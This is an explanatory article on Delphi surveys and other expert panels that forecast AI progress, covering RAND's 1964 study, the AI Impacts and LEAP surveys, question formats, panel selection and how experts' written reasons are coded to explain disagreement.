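# Delphi surveys of AI forecasts and the coding of experts' reasons for disagreement

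## What a Delphi survey is and why it asks for reasons

A Delphi survey collects judgments from a group of experts without bringing them together. The experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organizers summarize the answers without names, send the summary back to the panel, and invite everyone to answer again. Each pass of questions followed by feedback is called a round, and a Delphi survey has at least two. People mostly use the method to forecast technology and to write medical guidelines, when the available data are not enough to answer the question.

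Many Delphi surveys also ask respondents to explain their answers. This matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because experts often give dates for the same milestone that are decades apart, and a median date doesn't show why. Some surveys therefore collect a written explanation, called a rationale, with each forecast. Researchers then break the rationales into single considerations, or reasons, and sort those into categories. A survey can collect many reasons without establishing whether they account for the spread of the forecasts.

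### The four features, and three designs that lack some of them

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists the defining features of a Delphi survey as unattributed answers, controlled feedback over several rounds, and a statistical score for the group. The panel never learns who gave which answer, and respondents can revise their answers from one round to the next. The organizers decide what the panel sees between rounds (usually a median and a range, sometimes a selection of reasons), and respondents do not argue with one another directly. Because the result is a statistical summary, the panel never has to agree on a common text.

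The Delphi method was designed to keep the benefits of a committee without the undue influence that a good speaker or a famous name can have in a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, the Californian research organization where the method began, had some evidence for this concern. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments with students in which face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not.

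Much of the evidence on AI forecasts comes from designs that resemble a Delphi survey and are not one.

| Design | Do the same people answer again? | Do they see one another's answers? | Do the organizers score accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey | Yes, on the same question | Yes, as an anonymous summary | Rarely |
| One-off survey | No | No | Rarely |
| Repeated panel survey | Yes, at intervals, often on new questions | Only if the organizers choose to show them | Sometimes, as questions come due |
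| Forecasting tournament | Usually | Often, in teams or in open comments | Yes, this is its purpose |

The differences affect how useful a rationale is. A respondent in a one-off survey writes without seeing any opposing argument, while a tournament forecaster may be writing to persuade teammates. Delphi surveys about AI don't have to ask for forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the method in *Forecasting AI Progress* to rank research questions about AI forecasting by importance and feasibility. They invited 32 experts; 15 took part and 12 finished.

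### The RAND studies

RAND's early work on combining expert opinion included a project to find the best way to pool the published picks of horse-racing handicappers, whose forecasts anyone can check within a day. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first account of the Delphi method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They describe the method's aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts, through a series of detailed questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. They asked experts for their reasons as a means of reaching that consensus.

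The first large application followed within a year. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons, and asked them to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Of the about 150 people they approached, 82 returned at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and each round drew an average of 14.5 replies per panel.

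The science panel is the best illustration of the procedure. In the first round, its members named breakthroughs they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years, producing a list of 49 items. In the second, they spread their probability for each item over a series of time periods. Gordon and Helmer used each person's answer to work out the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of happening. They then took the median and quartiles of these years (the quartiles are the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers). Reliable weather forecasts, for example, had a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988.

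Respondents first gave reasons in the third round. For each item still in dispute, they gave the years by which they put the probability at 50% and at 90%. Anyone whose 50% year fell in the early or late period marked on the form had to explain why briefly. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) later made it a general rule that respondents outside the interquartile range, the middle half of the answers, should defend or reconsider their answers. In the fourth round, the panel saw the majority view alongside the minority's reasons and answered once more.

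For one item, on drugs that change personality, the median date was 2050 at first and 2000 in the next round. The panel then read the minority's case for a late date, which was that research had barely begun and the public would react badly. The median moved to 1983, further from the minority's view, and the quartile range narrowed from 1980–2033 to 1980–2000. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the item, and people had joined and left the panel, so it is unknown whether the median moved because the panel weighed the argument and rejected it. Across all the repeated questions, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths of the original one.

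Gordon and Helmer wanted experts to give reasons because seeing them might help other experts notice considerations they had overlooked or dismissed too quickly. They also hoped that experts forced to put their reasons into words might supply the beginnings of a theory of the subject. They wrote that they should have insisted on explicit reasons for minority opinions and let the panel criticize those reasons, even if that took another round.

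### What the panel forecast for machine intelligence

The automation panel first considered an item about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. Opinions varied so widely that the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with an item that was easier to check, about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also passed on a minority's argument that the machine would come early because problems such as generalized pattern recognition would be solved by then. The median moved to 1990, and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000.

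The forecast was wrong by more than three decades. No computer could do this in 1990 or 2000, and general-purpose AI models that could read such questions and diagrams and answer them at roughly that level appeared only in the mid-2020s. The minority had identified a real obstacle but badly misjudged how long it would last. The third-round range ran to 2025 and so reached the right period, but the last round narrowed the range and moved it away from the correct date. This is only one item, but it shows that a panel can converge without becoming more accurate.

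The rest of the study had a mixed record. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reviews it favorably and finds that many of the predictions came true, including artificial organs. But the panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, which was about a billion too low. Criticism of the method also came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable, scientifically unvalidated, and useful only as an informal exercise to prompt ideas.

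### Why two experts give different dates

Forecasts can differ for four reasons in the everyday sense of the word, and only some of these concern the future.

Experts may read the same question differently. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, compares two milestones from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Two experts with identical views of the future could give dates 69 years apart if one took a loosely worded question to mean the first milestone and the other took it to mean the second.

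Experts may disagree because they have different information. RAND's weapons panel is an extreme case, because only some members had access to military secrets. Those members were also less free to explain their answers, which shows a limit of asking for written reasons.

Experts may share the facts but hold different models of how progress works. When the science panel considered the chemical correction of hereditary defects, a minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach in the womb, so the technique would have to wait until gestation outside the body was possible. The minority's claim was about which step depends on which, and more data about the state of genetics in 1964 would not have settled it. Disagreement of this kind seems common in AI. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organizations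 and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Finally, experts who hold the same belief may give different numbers. In the 1964 study, the year by which respondents thought an event 90% likely was typically 1.8 times as far in the future as the year by which they thought it 50% likely. If one expert answers "when will this happen?" with a year by which they are fairly sure it will, and another with a year by which it is as likely as not, the first will give a much later year even if the two agree completely. Framing the same AI milestone differently can also shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

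Only differences in experts' information and models of progress count as reasons in explaining their disagreement. These differences involve claims about the world that another expert can check, dispute or come to accept. Misread questions and habits in choosing numbers are measurement errors, which better questions can reduce.

It is not always easy to tell from a rationale whether an expert had a real reason for a late date or had misread the question. The minority who expected the public to resist personality drugs had a real reason if the item was about widespread use, but had misread it if it was about whether chemists could make such drugs. The item originally referred to popular use, and Gordon and Helmer later changed this to use that was both widespread and socially accepted. For the item on hereditary defects, they specified feasibility and left out acceptance. Public hostility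 would therefore be a good reason for a late date on the drug item but irrelevant to the item on hereditary defects.

### When a reason explains a disagreement

Experts' stated reasons explain a disagreement if they meet two conditions. First, knowing which reasons an expert gave should make it possible to predict whether that expert forecasts high or low. Second, an expert who stopped believing a reason should move to a different date or probability.

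Both conditions are necessary, as the 1964 population panel shows. Its members named three main influences on future population: acceptance of birth control, the pace of medical progress, and the world's ability to produce and distribute food. Nearly everyone took further medical progress for granted. They would presumably all have revised their forecasts if medicine had stalled, so this reason met the condition about change. But it could not explain why some forecasts were higher than others, because high and low forecasters shared it. Their answers varied most on acceptance of birth control, which is therefore a better candidate for explaining the spread.

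A survey can also fail in the opposite way, by building a link between reasons and forecasts into its questions, and this is easier to miss. Later in the same study, Gordon and Helmer asked panel members to divide 100 points among the factors behind their forecast of the death rate. People with a low forecast received a list that included medical advances, while people with a high forecast received one with *insufficient* medical advances in the same place. The completed forms showed who had forecast high, but only because the lists had been assigned by forecast. Asking outliers why their date is so early or so late has a similar effect, since it encourages them to find an argument for a number they have already written down. Statistical tests of whether reasons predict forecasts therefore need reasons from the whole panel, including the people in the middle, in answer to a neutral question.

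Researchers have to vary a reason, at least hypothetically, to find out whether changing it would change the forecast. Gordon and Helmer did this when they asked each member of the war-prevention panel how far the probability of a major war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures that member favored. The median member cut their own estimate by 25% for the next ten years and by 33% for the next twenty-five. Members of the weapons panel similarly said when each weapon would be ready if things went on as they were, and when it would be ready under a crash program. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash program to cut the wait at least in half. In the last round, members had to give a single date and judge for themselves whether a crash program was likely. Measured by the narrowness of the quartile range, these forecasts were about 30% less precise than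 the dates that assumed no change. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the added uncertainty about whether a crash program would happen.

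## Choosing the panel and writing questions that can be compared

The organizers of a survey choose the panel and write the questions before anyone writes a rationale. Later analysis can only partly correct mistakes made at this stage. For example, a panel drawn mostly from one circle can misrepresent what a field thinks.

### Question formats

An expert's view of when an event will happen can be drawn as a curve showing the expert's probability that it will have happened by each future year. The curve can only stay level or rise. Organizers usually ask for two or three points on it. They can name a year and ask for the probability (a fixed-year question), or name a probability, such as 50%, and ask for the year (a fixed-probability question).

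A quantile question applies the second approach to an amount. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses many such questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Experts named a value that they thought the share had a 25% chance of falling below, then did the same for 50% and 75%. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Organizers can also ask for a single best guess, but that doesn't show how uncertain the expert is.

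| Format | Answer | What it allows later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-year | A probability | Scoring when the year arrives; measuring how far a hypothetical event would move the forecast | Answers bunch at 0% for early years and at 100% for late ones |
| Fixed-probability | A year | Expressing disagreement in years; seeing the range of dates each expert considers plausible | "Never" has no date, and a few very late answers distort averages |
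| Quantile | An amount | Separating within-expert uncertainty from between-expert disagreement | Researchers must assume a shape for the rest of the distribution |

The bunching can hide disagreement. In a 2023 survey, the median probability that machines would be able to take over every occupation within ten years was 0%. At least half of the people who answered that question therefore said 0%, though some of them may have expected full automation in thirty years and others in three hundred.

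### The same milestone in two formats

The best evidence that format matters comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses. Some date questions used the fixed-year format and others used the fixed-probability format. The two formats are logically equivalent because they give different points on the same curve, but the answers differed on every forecasting question. The researchers had no evidence about which format was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

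The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with 2,778 responses and a response rate of 15%. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one format for the whole questionnaire. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents given the fixed-year format placed a 50% chance of reaching that point 34 years away, while those given the fixed-probability format placed it 17 years away.

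These figures come from curves the researchers fitted to the answers, but the raw answers show the same thing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent in the fixed-probability group reached 50% at 20 years. The median respondent in the fixed-year group gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

The formats were assigned at random, so differences between the experts cannot account for this gap. A researcher who pooled the two groups and looked for reasons behind the early and late dates would be trying to explain a spread that the questionnaire had partly created. But format accounts for only some of the spread. Within the fixed-probability group, the middle 70% of answers for the even-odds date ran from 7 to 50 years. These experts all answered the same question, so their reasons might explain the remaining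 differences.

If a survey mixes formats, researchers must also fit a curve to each person's answers, because a probability for 2043 and a date for 50% are not directly comparable. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a probability of 90% after 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves made little difference to the overall average. They matter more in a study of disagreement, because a poor fit misstates what an individual believes and may seem to contradict that person's rationale.

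To test experts' reasons, organizers should therefore give every respondent the same question format. If they want to use both formats, they should assign them at random and compare reasons within each format. They should also name calendar years in the questions. AI Impacts asked about periods such as "10 years" from the survey date, so each new survey asked about different years, and comparing the surveys also required fitted curves.

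### Tasks and occupations

Wording produced an even larger gap than format. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In all three surveys, respondents put full automation more than sixty years later than machines that can do every task. Yet an occupation would seem to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

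| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, so a few unusual answers cannot explain the difference. Both definitions that year included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the answers should not have reflected the time businesses would need to adopt the machines, which is the reason Sarma and colleagues give for the difference. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, which Grace and colleagues list as a possible explanation.

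They also point to other differences between the two sets of questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more distant. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Since the two sets differed in several ways, nobody can tell which difference produced the gap, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know.

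Müller and Bostrom ran an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They first asked which research approaches would contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs, so that respondents would think about what such machines would require before giving a date. They also wanted to know whether respondents who favored a particular approach would give later dates, and found no relevant correlation. This is an early negative result on whether experts' views of how AI will develop predict their forecasts, though ticking items on a list of 17 is a crude substitute for a rationale.

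Müller and Bostrom's milestone was a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later regretted not saying whether "most" referred to the number of professions or to the professions in which most people work. LEAP tries to avoid such problems by giving respondents detailed resolution criteria with each question. This helps, but respondents still read questions differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people had misunderstood it. Another question asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. In their rationales, people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while people with low forecasts tended to apply a stricter test.

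### Questions that allow "never"

Some experts think a milestone will never arrive, and a question that asks only for a year gives them no way to answer. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants chose "never" when the organizers asked how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box beside each of their three dates. Of their 170 respondents, 1.2% ticked it for the 10% date, 4.1% for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. They left these answers out of their averages, which made the panel's forecasts look earlier than they were. For the 90% date, counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date given would have moved the median from the published 2075 to roughly the 60th percentile of those dates.

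In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some people typed "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years. This has almost no effect on a median but makes a mean of the years useless. For the number of years until full automation had an even chance of happening, the median raw answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The definition required a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical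 occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The median expert gave 80% for the first question. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to read 2050 as the even-odds date for AGI, but that date holds only if AGI arrives this century. Suppose that a single expert gave exactly these answers. To find the overall probability for a given year, multiply the probability for that year by the 80% chance that the event happens before 2100 at all:

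| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That conditional probability is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. If it rises evenly between those years, the even-odds date is 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the figure most readers would remember.

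The four published figures are separate medians, so together they may not describe any actual panelist. To get a result for the panel, researchers should do this calculation for each expert and then take the median of the results.

The two-part question also helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose two experts both give the conditional dates in the table, but one thinks the event 95% likely before 2100 and the other 60%. The first expert's overall probability reaches 50% in 2051 or 2052, and the second's only after 2065. Their two-part answers show that they agree about speed but disagree about whether the event will happen this century, while a single date question would make them appear to disagree about speed. A good rationale from either expert should address whether the event will happen this century.

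### Who is on the panel

The choice of groups affected the result of Müller and Bostrom's survey. They invited people from two sets of conferences with which they had close ties, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 highly cited AI authors. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 10% in the Greek association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and its median even-odds date was 2040, the same as the median for the whole survey. The medians of the other groups were 2048 or 2050.

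AI Impacts surveyed a more uniform population, people who had published at major conferences, and kept its invitations vague so that those with strong opinions about AI's future would not be especially likely to reply. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put high-level machine intelligence 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia still gave forecasts 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A panel's regional mix can therefore shift its median even when response rates are similar across regions.

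LEAP's organizers wanted the people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. For their first three surveys, in 2025, they had 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists
- 76 employees of the AI industry
- 68 economists
- 119 policy specialists

The researchers found candidates through citation counts, conference papers, company and think-tank staff lists, and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and they let invitees recommend others. Most of the people they approached did not take part. Of the 1,640 people on the full industry list, 57 completed a survey. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had already spent many hours on the institute's earlier studies.

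Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The organizers also award prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, formulas under which people can expect the best score if they report what they believe. Panelists explain each forecast in writing, and the best rationales also win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

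The experts who joined differed from those on the original invitation list in two ways that might affect their views of AI. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents. (The organizers counted broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk.) The share who worked at the top AI laboratories fell from 18% of the list to 8% of respondents.

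Murphy and colleagues corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts how much each answer counts until the sample resembles the target group on several characteristics. People with ties to Effective Altruism then made up 12% of the weighted expert sample, and laboratory employees made up 16%. The weighting hardly changed the forecasts, since the typical change in an expert median was zero in each of the three surveys, and the largest change on any question was 0.38 standard deviations of the forecasts.

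The extra Effective Altruists therefore don't seem to have produced LEAP's main results. The correction for laboratory employees is less reassuring, because it gives double weight to the few who joined and assumes that their colleagues who declined hold similar views. The check also covered only medians, so it doesn't show whether weighting would change how much the panel disagrees.

A panel's mix of professions seems to have little effect on its forecasts. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), only 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists and AI company employees gave similar forecasts as groups, but experts within each group disagreed widely, so explaining the disagreement requires looking at individual experts.

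### Forecasting the panel's own opinion

Accuracy prizes require questions that someone can eventually settle, but many important questions about AI have no official answer. LEAP's organizers sometimes deal with this by asking forecasters to predict what the panel will later say. In the first survey, they described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the closest to reality. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The report presented these predicted shares as the chances of slow and rapid progress.

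Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised three objections, including that the report left out the words "best matching". A respondent can choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without expecting everything in it to happen.

A second objection was that the share of votes for an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Bouchard compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer close to 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely, close to 0%.

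The AI question is less clear-cut than an eruption, which makes the answers even harder to interpret. The same beliefs can lead to three different answers, depending on the scoring rule and how the expert reads the question. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 25% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%, which is the best answer if the organizers score by squared error. If they score by absolute error, the best answer is 10%, the share in the more likely case. If the expert misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the answer would be 25%.

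Bouchard's remaining objection was to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. No option described little or no progress, so the list might have led respondents to treat considerable progress as the minimum. As evidence that presentation can greatly affect answers, Bouchard cited a 2023 survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events.

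One of LEAP's authors replied on the forum where the critique appeared and agreed to restore "best matching". The author defended the scenarios, arguing that a panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the closest, that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author thought the extinction example showed a difficulty specific to measuring very small probabilities. The author also defended presenting the answers as probabilities, saying that a group's later judgment can stand in for a fact nobody can check directly, and that this made it possible to reward accuracy.

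The institute later conceded the point about the probabilities. By December 2, 2025, it had revised both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario, but it did not change the scenarios. Bouchard pointed out that nobody can know how much the missing option affected the answers, if at all, without a second version of the question to compare.

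The new wording describes the question accurately but doesn't show how respondents understood it. Some probably forecast a share of votes and others gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the spread of answers is a poor measure of disagreement about AI. Organizers could avoid this by asking each expert for their own probability of a given scenario and, separately, for the probability that most of the panel will choose it. They could then award a prize based on the second answer and use the first as the record of what the expert believes.

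The 2026 question about AGI is better in this respect because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. It still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. One expert might expect AGI in 2040 but think that colleagues will take ten years to admit it, while another expects AGI in 2050 and immediate agreement. Both should answer 2050, and only their rationales could show how their beliefs differ.

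## Asking experts for their reasons

A rationale can explain a forecast only if the same person gives both in response to the same question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) at Elon University canvassed 328 experts in the fall of 2023, and 166 of them wrote about how AI would have changed life by 2040. On three questions about AGI, including whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that it had arrived, the 231 who answered split almost evenly, but the center had not asked them to explain their answers. The essays were about society in general, so they do little to explain why the experts disagreed about AGI.

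Asking for text also reduces the number of responses. In the same canvassing, 251 people answered at least one multiple-choice question, about one and a half times as many as wrote an essay. Organizers can ask for reasons in five main ways, and each gives coders different material.

| How organizers ask | What coders can record | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free text after every forecast | Reasons in the experts' own words, from the whole panel | Whether an expert rejected an unmentioned reason or never thought of it |
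| Free text from outliers only | The arguments for extreme forecasts | The reasons of everyone near the median |
| Separate boxes for and against | Which considerations an expert sees on each side | How much each one counted |
| Closed list to tick or rate | Whether each expert accepts or rejects each item | Reasons that are not on the list, and what experts would have named unprompted |
| Interview | What a vague reason means, and whether it affected the number | Large samples and identical questions |

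### Free text and the problem of silence

Free text, which LEAP uses, is useful mainly because it lets experts raise points the organizers never considered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on LEAP's second survey, describes answers to a question about AI's share of US electricity consumption. People with low forecasts often pointed out that electric vehicles could increase total consumption, so AI's share might stay small even if its data centers used far more power. Someone listing reasons about AI could easily have left out electric vehicles.

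Experts' free-text answers can also show disagreements that don't appear in their numerical forecasts. In the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues sharply without any growth in their workforces. The institute found such differences even among people whose forecasts pointed in the same direction.

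The weakness of free text is that when experts don't mention something, readers can't tell why. On LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, many people with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of the AI company DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. People with low forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, generally "don't mention this or dismiss corporate pronouncements". An expert who dismissed the statement had already weighed it, while an expert who had never heard of it might have given a higher forecast after reading it. Similarly, the report says that high forecasters mostly either ignored the fact that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years or argued that AI had changed the situation.

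If coders assume that experts reject any belief they don't mention, they can find an explanation where none exists. Suppose that 60% of the experts who forecast early dates and 60% of those who forecast late dates believe that AI will need a new architecture. The belief can't explain why their dates differ. But because it supports a late date, perhaps half of the believers with late dates mention it, and only a tenth of those with early dates. Coders will then find it in 30% of the late rationales and 6% of the early ones, and it will look like a strong predictor of late dates. If the organizers had asked every expert about the belief directly, both figures would have been 60%.

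### Outliers, two boxes, and interviews

Asking only outliers for their reasons, as RAND did in 1964, saves most of the panel some work and suits a survey meant to show the majority what the minority thinks. But it is a poor basis for coding, because researchers can't tell whether people in the middle share the reasons given at one extreme or accept both sets and balance them.

Giving experts separate boxes for reasons that support and oppose their forecast partly solves the problem of silence. If an expert with an early date enters the main argument for a late date in the "against" box, coders know that the expert has considered it. The boxes also show which way a consideration points, which a topic alone may not. In the electricity question, many low forecasters expected more efficient chips and software to limit consumption, while high forecasters largely thought that efficiency would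 make AI cheaper and so increase its use. The boxes would preserve this difference, which a single code for "efficiency" would hide. However, people sometimes fill an empty box just because it is there, with a point they don't take seriously. Organizers can reduce this problem by also asking which entry affected the forecast most.

Interviews and facilitated meetings allow follow-up questions, so an interviewer can ask about a reason the expert has not mentioned. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe several methods the OECD tried for collecting judgments from computer scientists, mainly on whether existing AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. In a 2016 pilot, experts met for two days to discuss 113 questions. The meeting helped them agree on what the task was, but it was expensive, limited the number of participants, and left little time for individual reflection.

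The OECD's later studies combined a survey with a three-hour online meeting, after which experts could revise their ratings. None of them did, though at the meetings they often said how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better. Anyone who coded the discussion and compared it with the survey would therefore have matched reasons to ratings that the experts no longer held. Baret and colleagues report that the project had to supplement the average ratings with an account of what the group concluded. An interviewer can avoid this mismatch by asking for a final number before the conversation ends.

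### Turning free text into a closed list

A closed list requires every expert to respond to every item. It also suggests answers. An expert who would never have thought of data quality as an obstacle may rate it as important when it appears on the list.

LEAP's organizers combined free text with a closed list. In the first survey, they asked panelists to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025, and those that experts would identify in 2030. They turned the most common answers into a list of seven limitations. In the second survey, panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each one was serious. These were the experts' answers:

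| Limitation | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Ability to generalize | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

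The design takes its options from the panel instead of from the organizers' own theories, and then gets an answer on each option from everyone who completes the question. The organizers used it again for barriers to the adoption of AI. Panelists wrote about these in the second survey, and in the third they received a list of eight:

- lack of reliability
- restrictive regulations
- cost
- data quality
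- difficulty of integration
- too few uses
- lack of AI literacy
- "social-cultural anomie"

The last item shows a risk in turning written reasons into a list. Anomie means a breakdown of shared norms, and probably few panelists would use the phrase themselves or understand it in the same way.

The most common reasons may also fail to explain why forecasts differ. A reason that almost everyone gives, such as medical progress in the 1964 population study, can't distinguish experts with high forecasts from those with low ones. A reason that only a tenth of the panel gives might explain an unusual group of forecasts, but it is unlikely to reach the list. Organizers who want to explain disagreement should also include reasons given mainly by experts who forecast early dates or mainly by those who forecast late ones.

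Experts also forecast the panel's opinion in LEAP's closed questions, so these questions have the same weakness as the one about slow and rapid progress. An expert may consider hallucination a minor problem and still expect 60% of colleagues to call it serious. The organizers could add a second column for each expert's own rating of each limitation.

One belief, about whether current methods are sufficient, could determine most of a panelist's seven ratings. When panelists explained their answers, those who expected the limitations to fade tended to say that more computing power, larger models and more data would improve several of them at once. Those who expected the limitations to persist often described them as interlinked and called for new architectures. Researchers who treated all seven ratings as independent reasons in a statistical analysis would then count the same belief several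 times.

Requiring every respondent to enter a number can also hide a lack of opinion. The public's median forecast was between 25% and 35% for every limitation, while the experts' medians ranged from 20% to 55%. The public's similar medians could mean that they expected all seven limitations to be about equally serious, but one would also expect nearly identical answers from people who had no particular view of metacognition, for example, and still had to enter a number. A "don't know" option would separate these people from those who had a view.

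### Asking what will enable or block AGI

In the eighth survey, LEAP's organizers also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Researchers can therefore compare the factors each person named with the dates that person gave for AGI. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it reported the dates but not the answers about factors.

Any analysis of answers to such a question has to allow for the year the question names. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 will describe what blocks it before 2040, while someone who expects it in 2032 will describe what enables it. If researchers found that people who gave more blocking factors also forecast later dates, they would mostly be measuring the forecasts a second time. The panel's median date for AGI was well after 2040, so most panelists probably had more to say about obstacles.

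Seeing *which* factors people choose would be more informative. If experts who name energy supply give dates around 2045 and experts who name missing scientific ideas give dates around 2070, the choice of obstacle helps explain the spread in dates. For the comparison to work, every panelist should rate every factor, whatever date they gave. Otherwise the organizers would repeat RAND's mistake of giving high and low forecasters different lists.

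### How much people write, and for what reward

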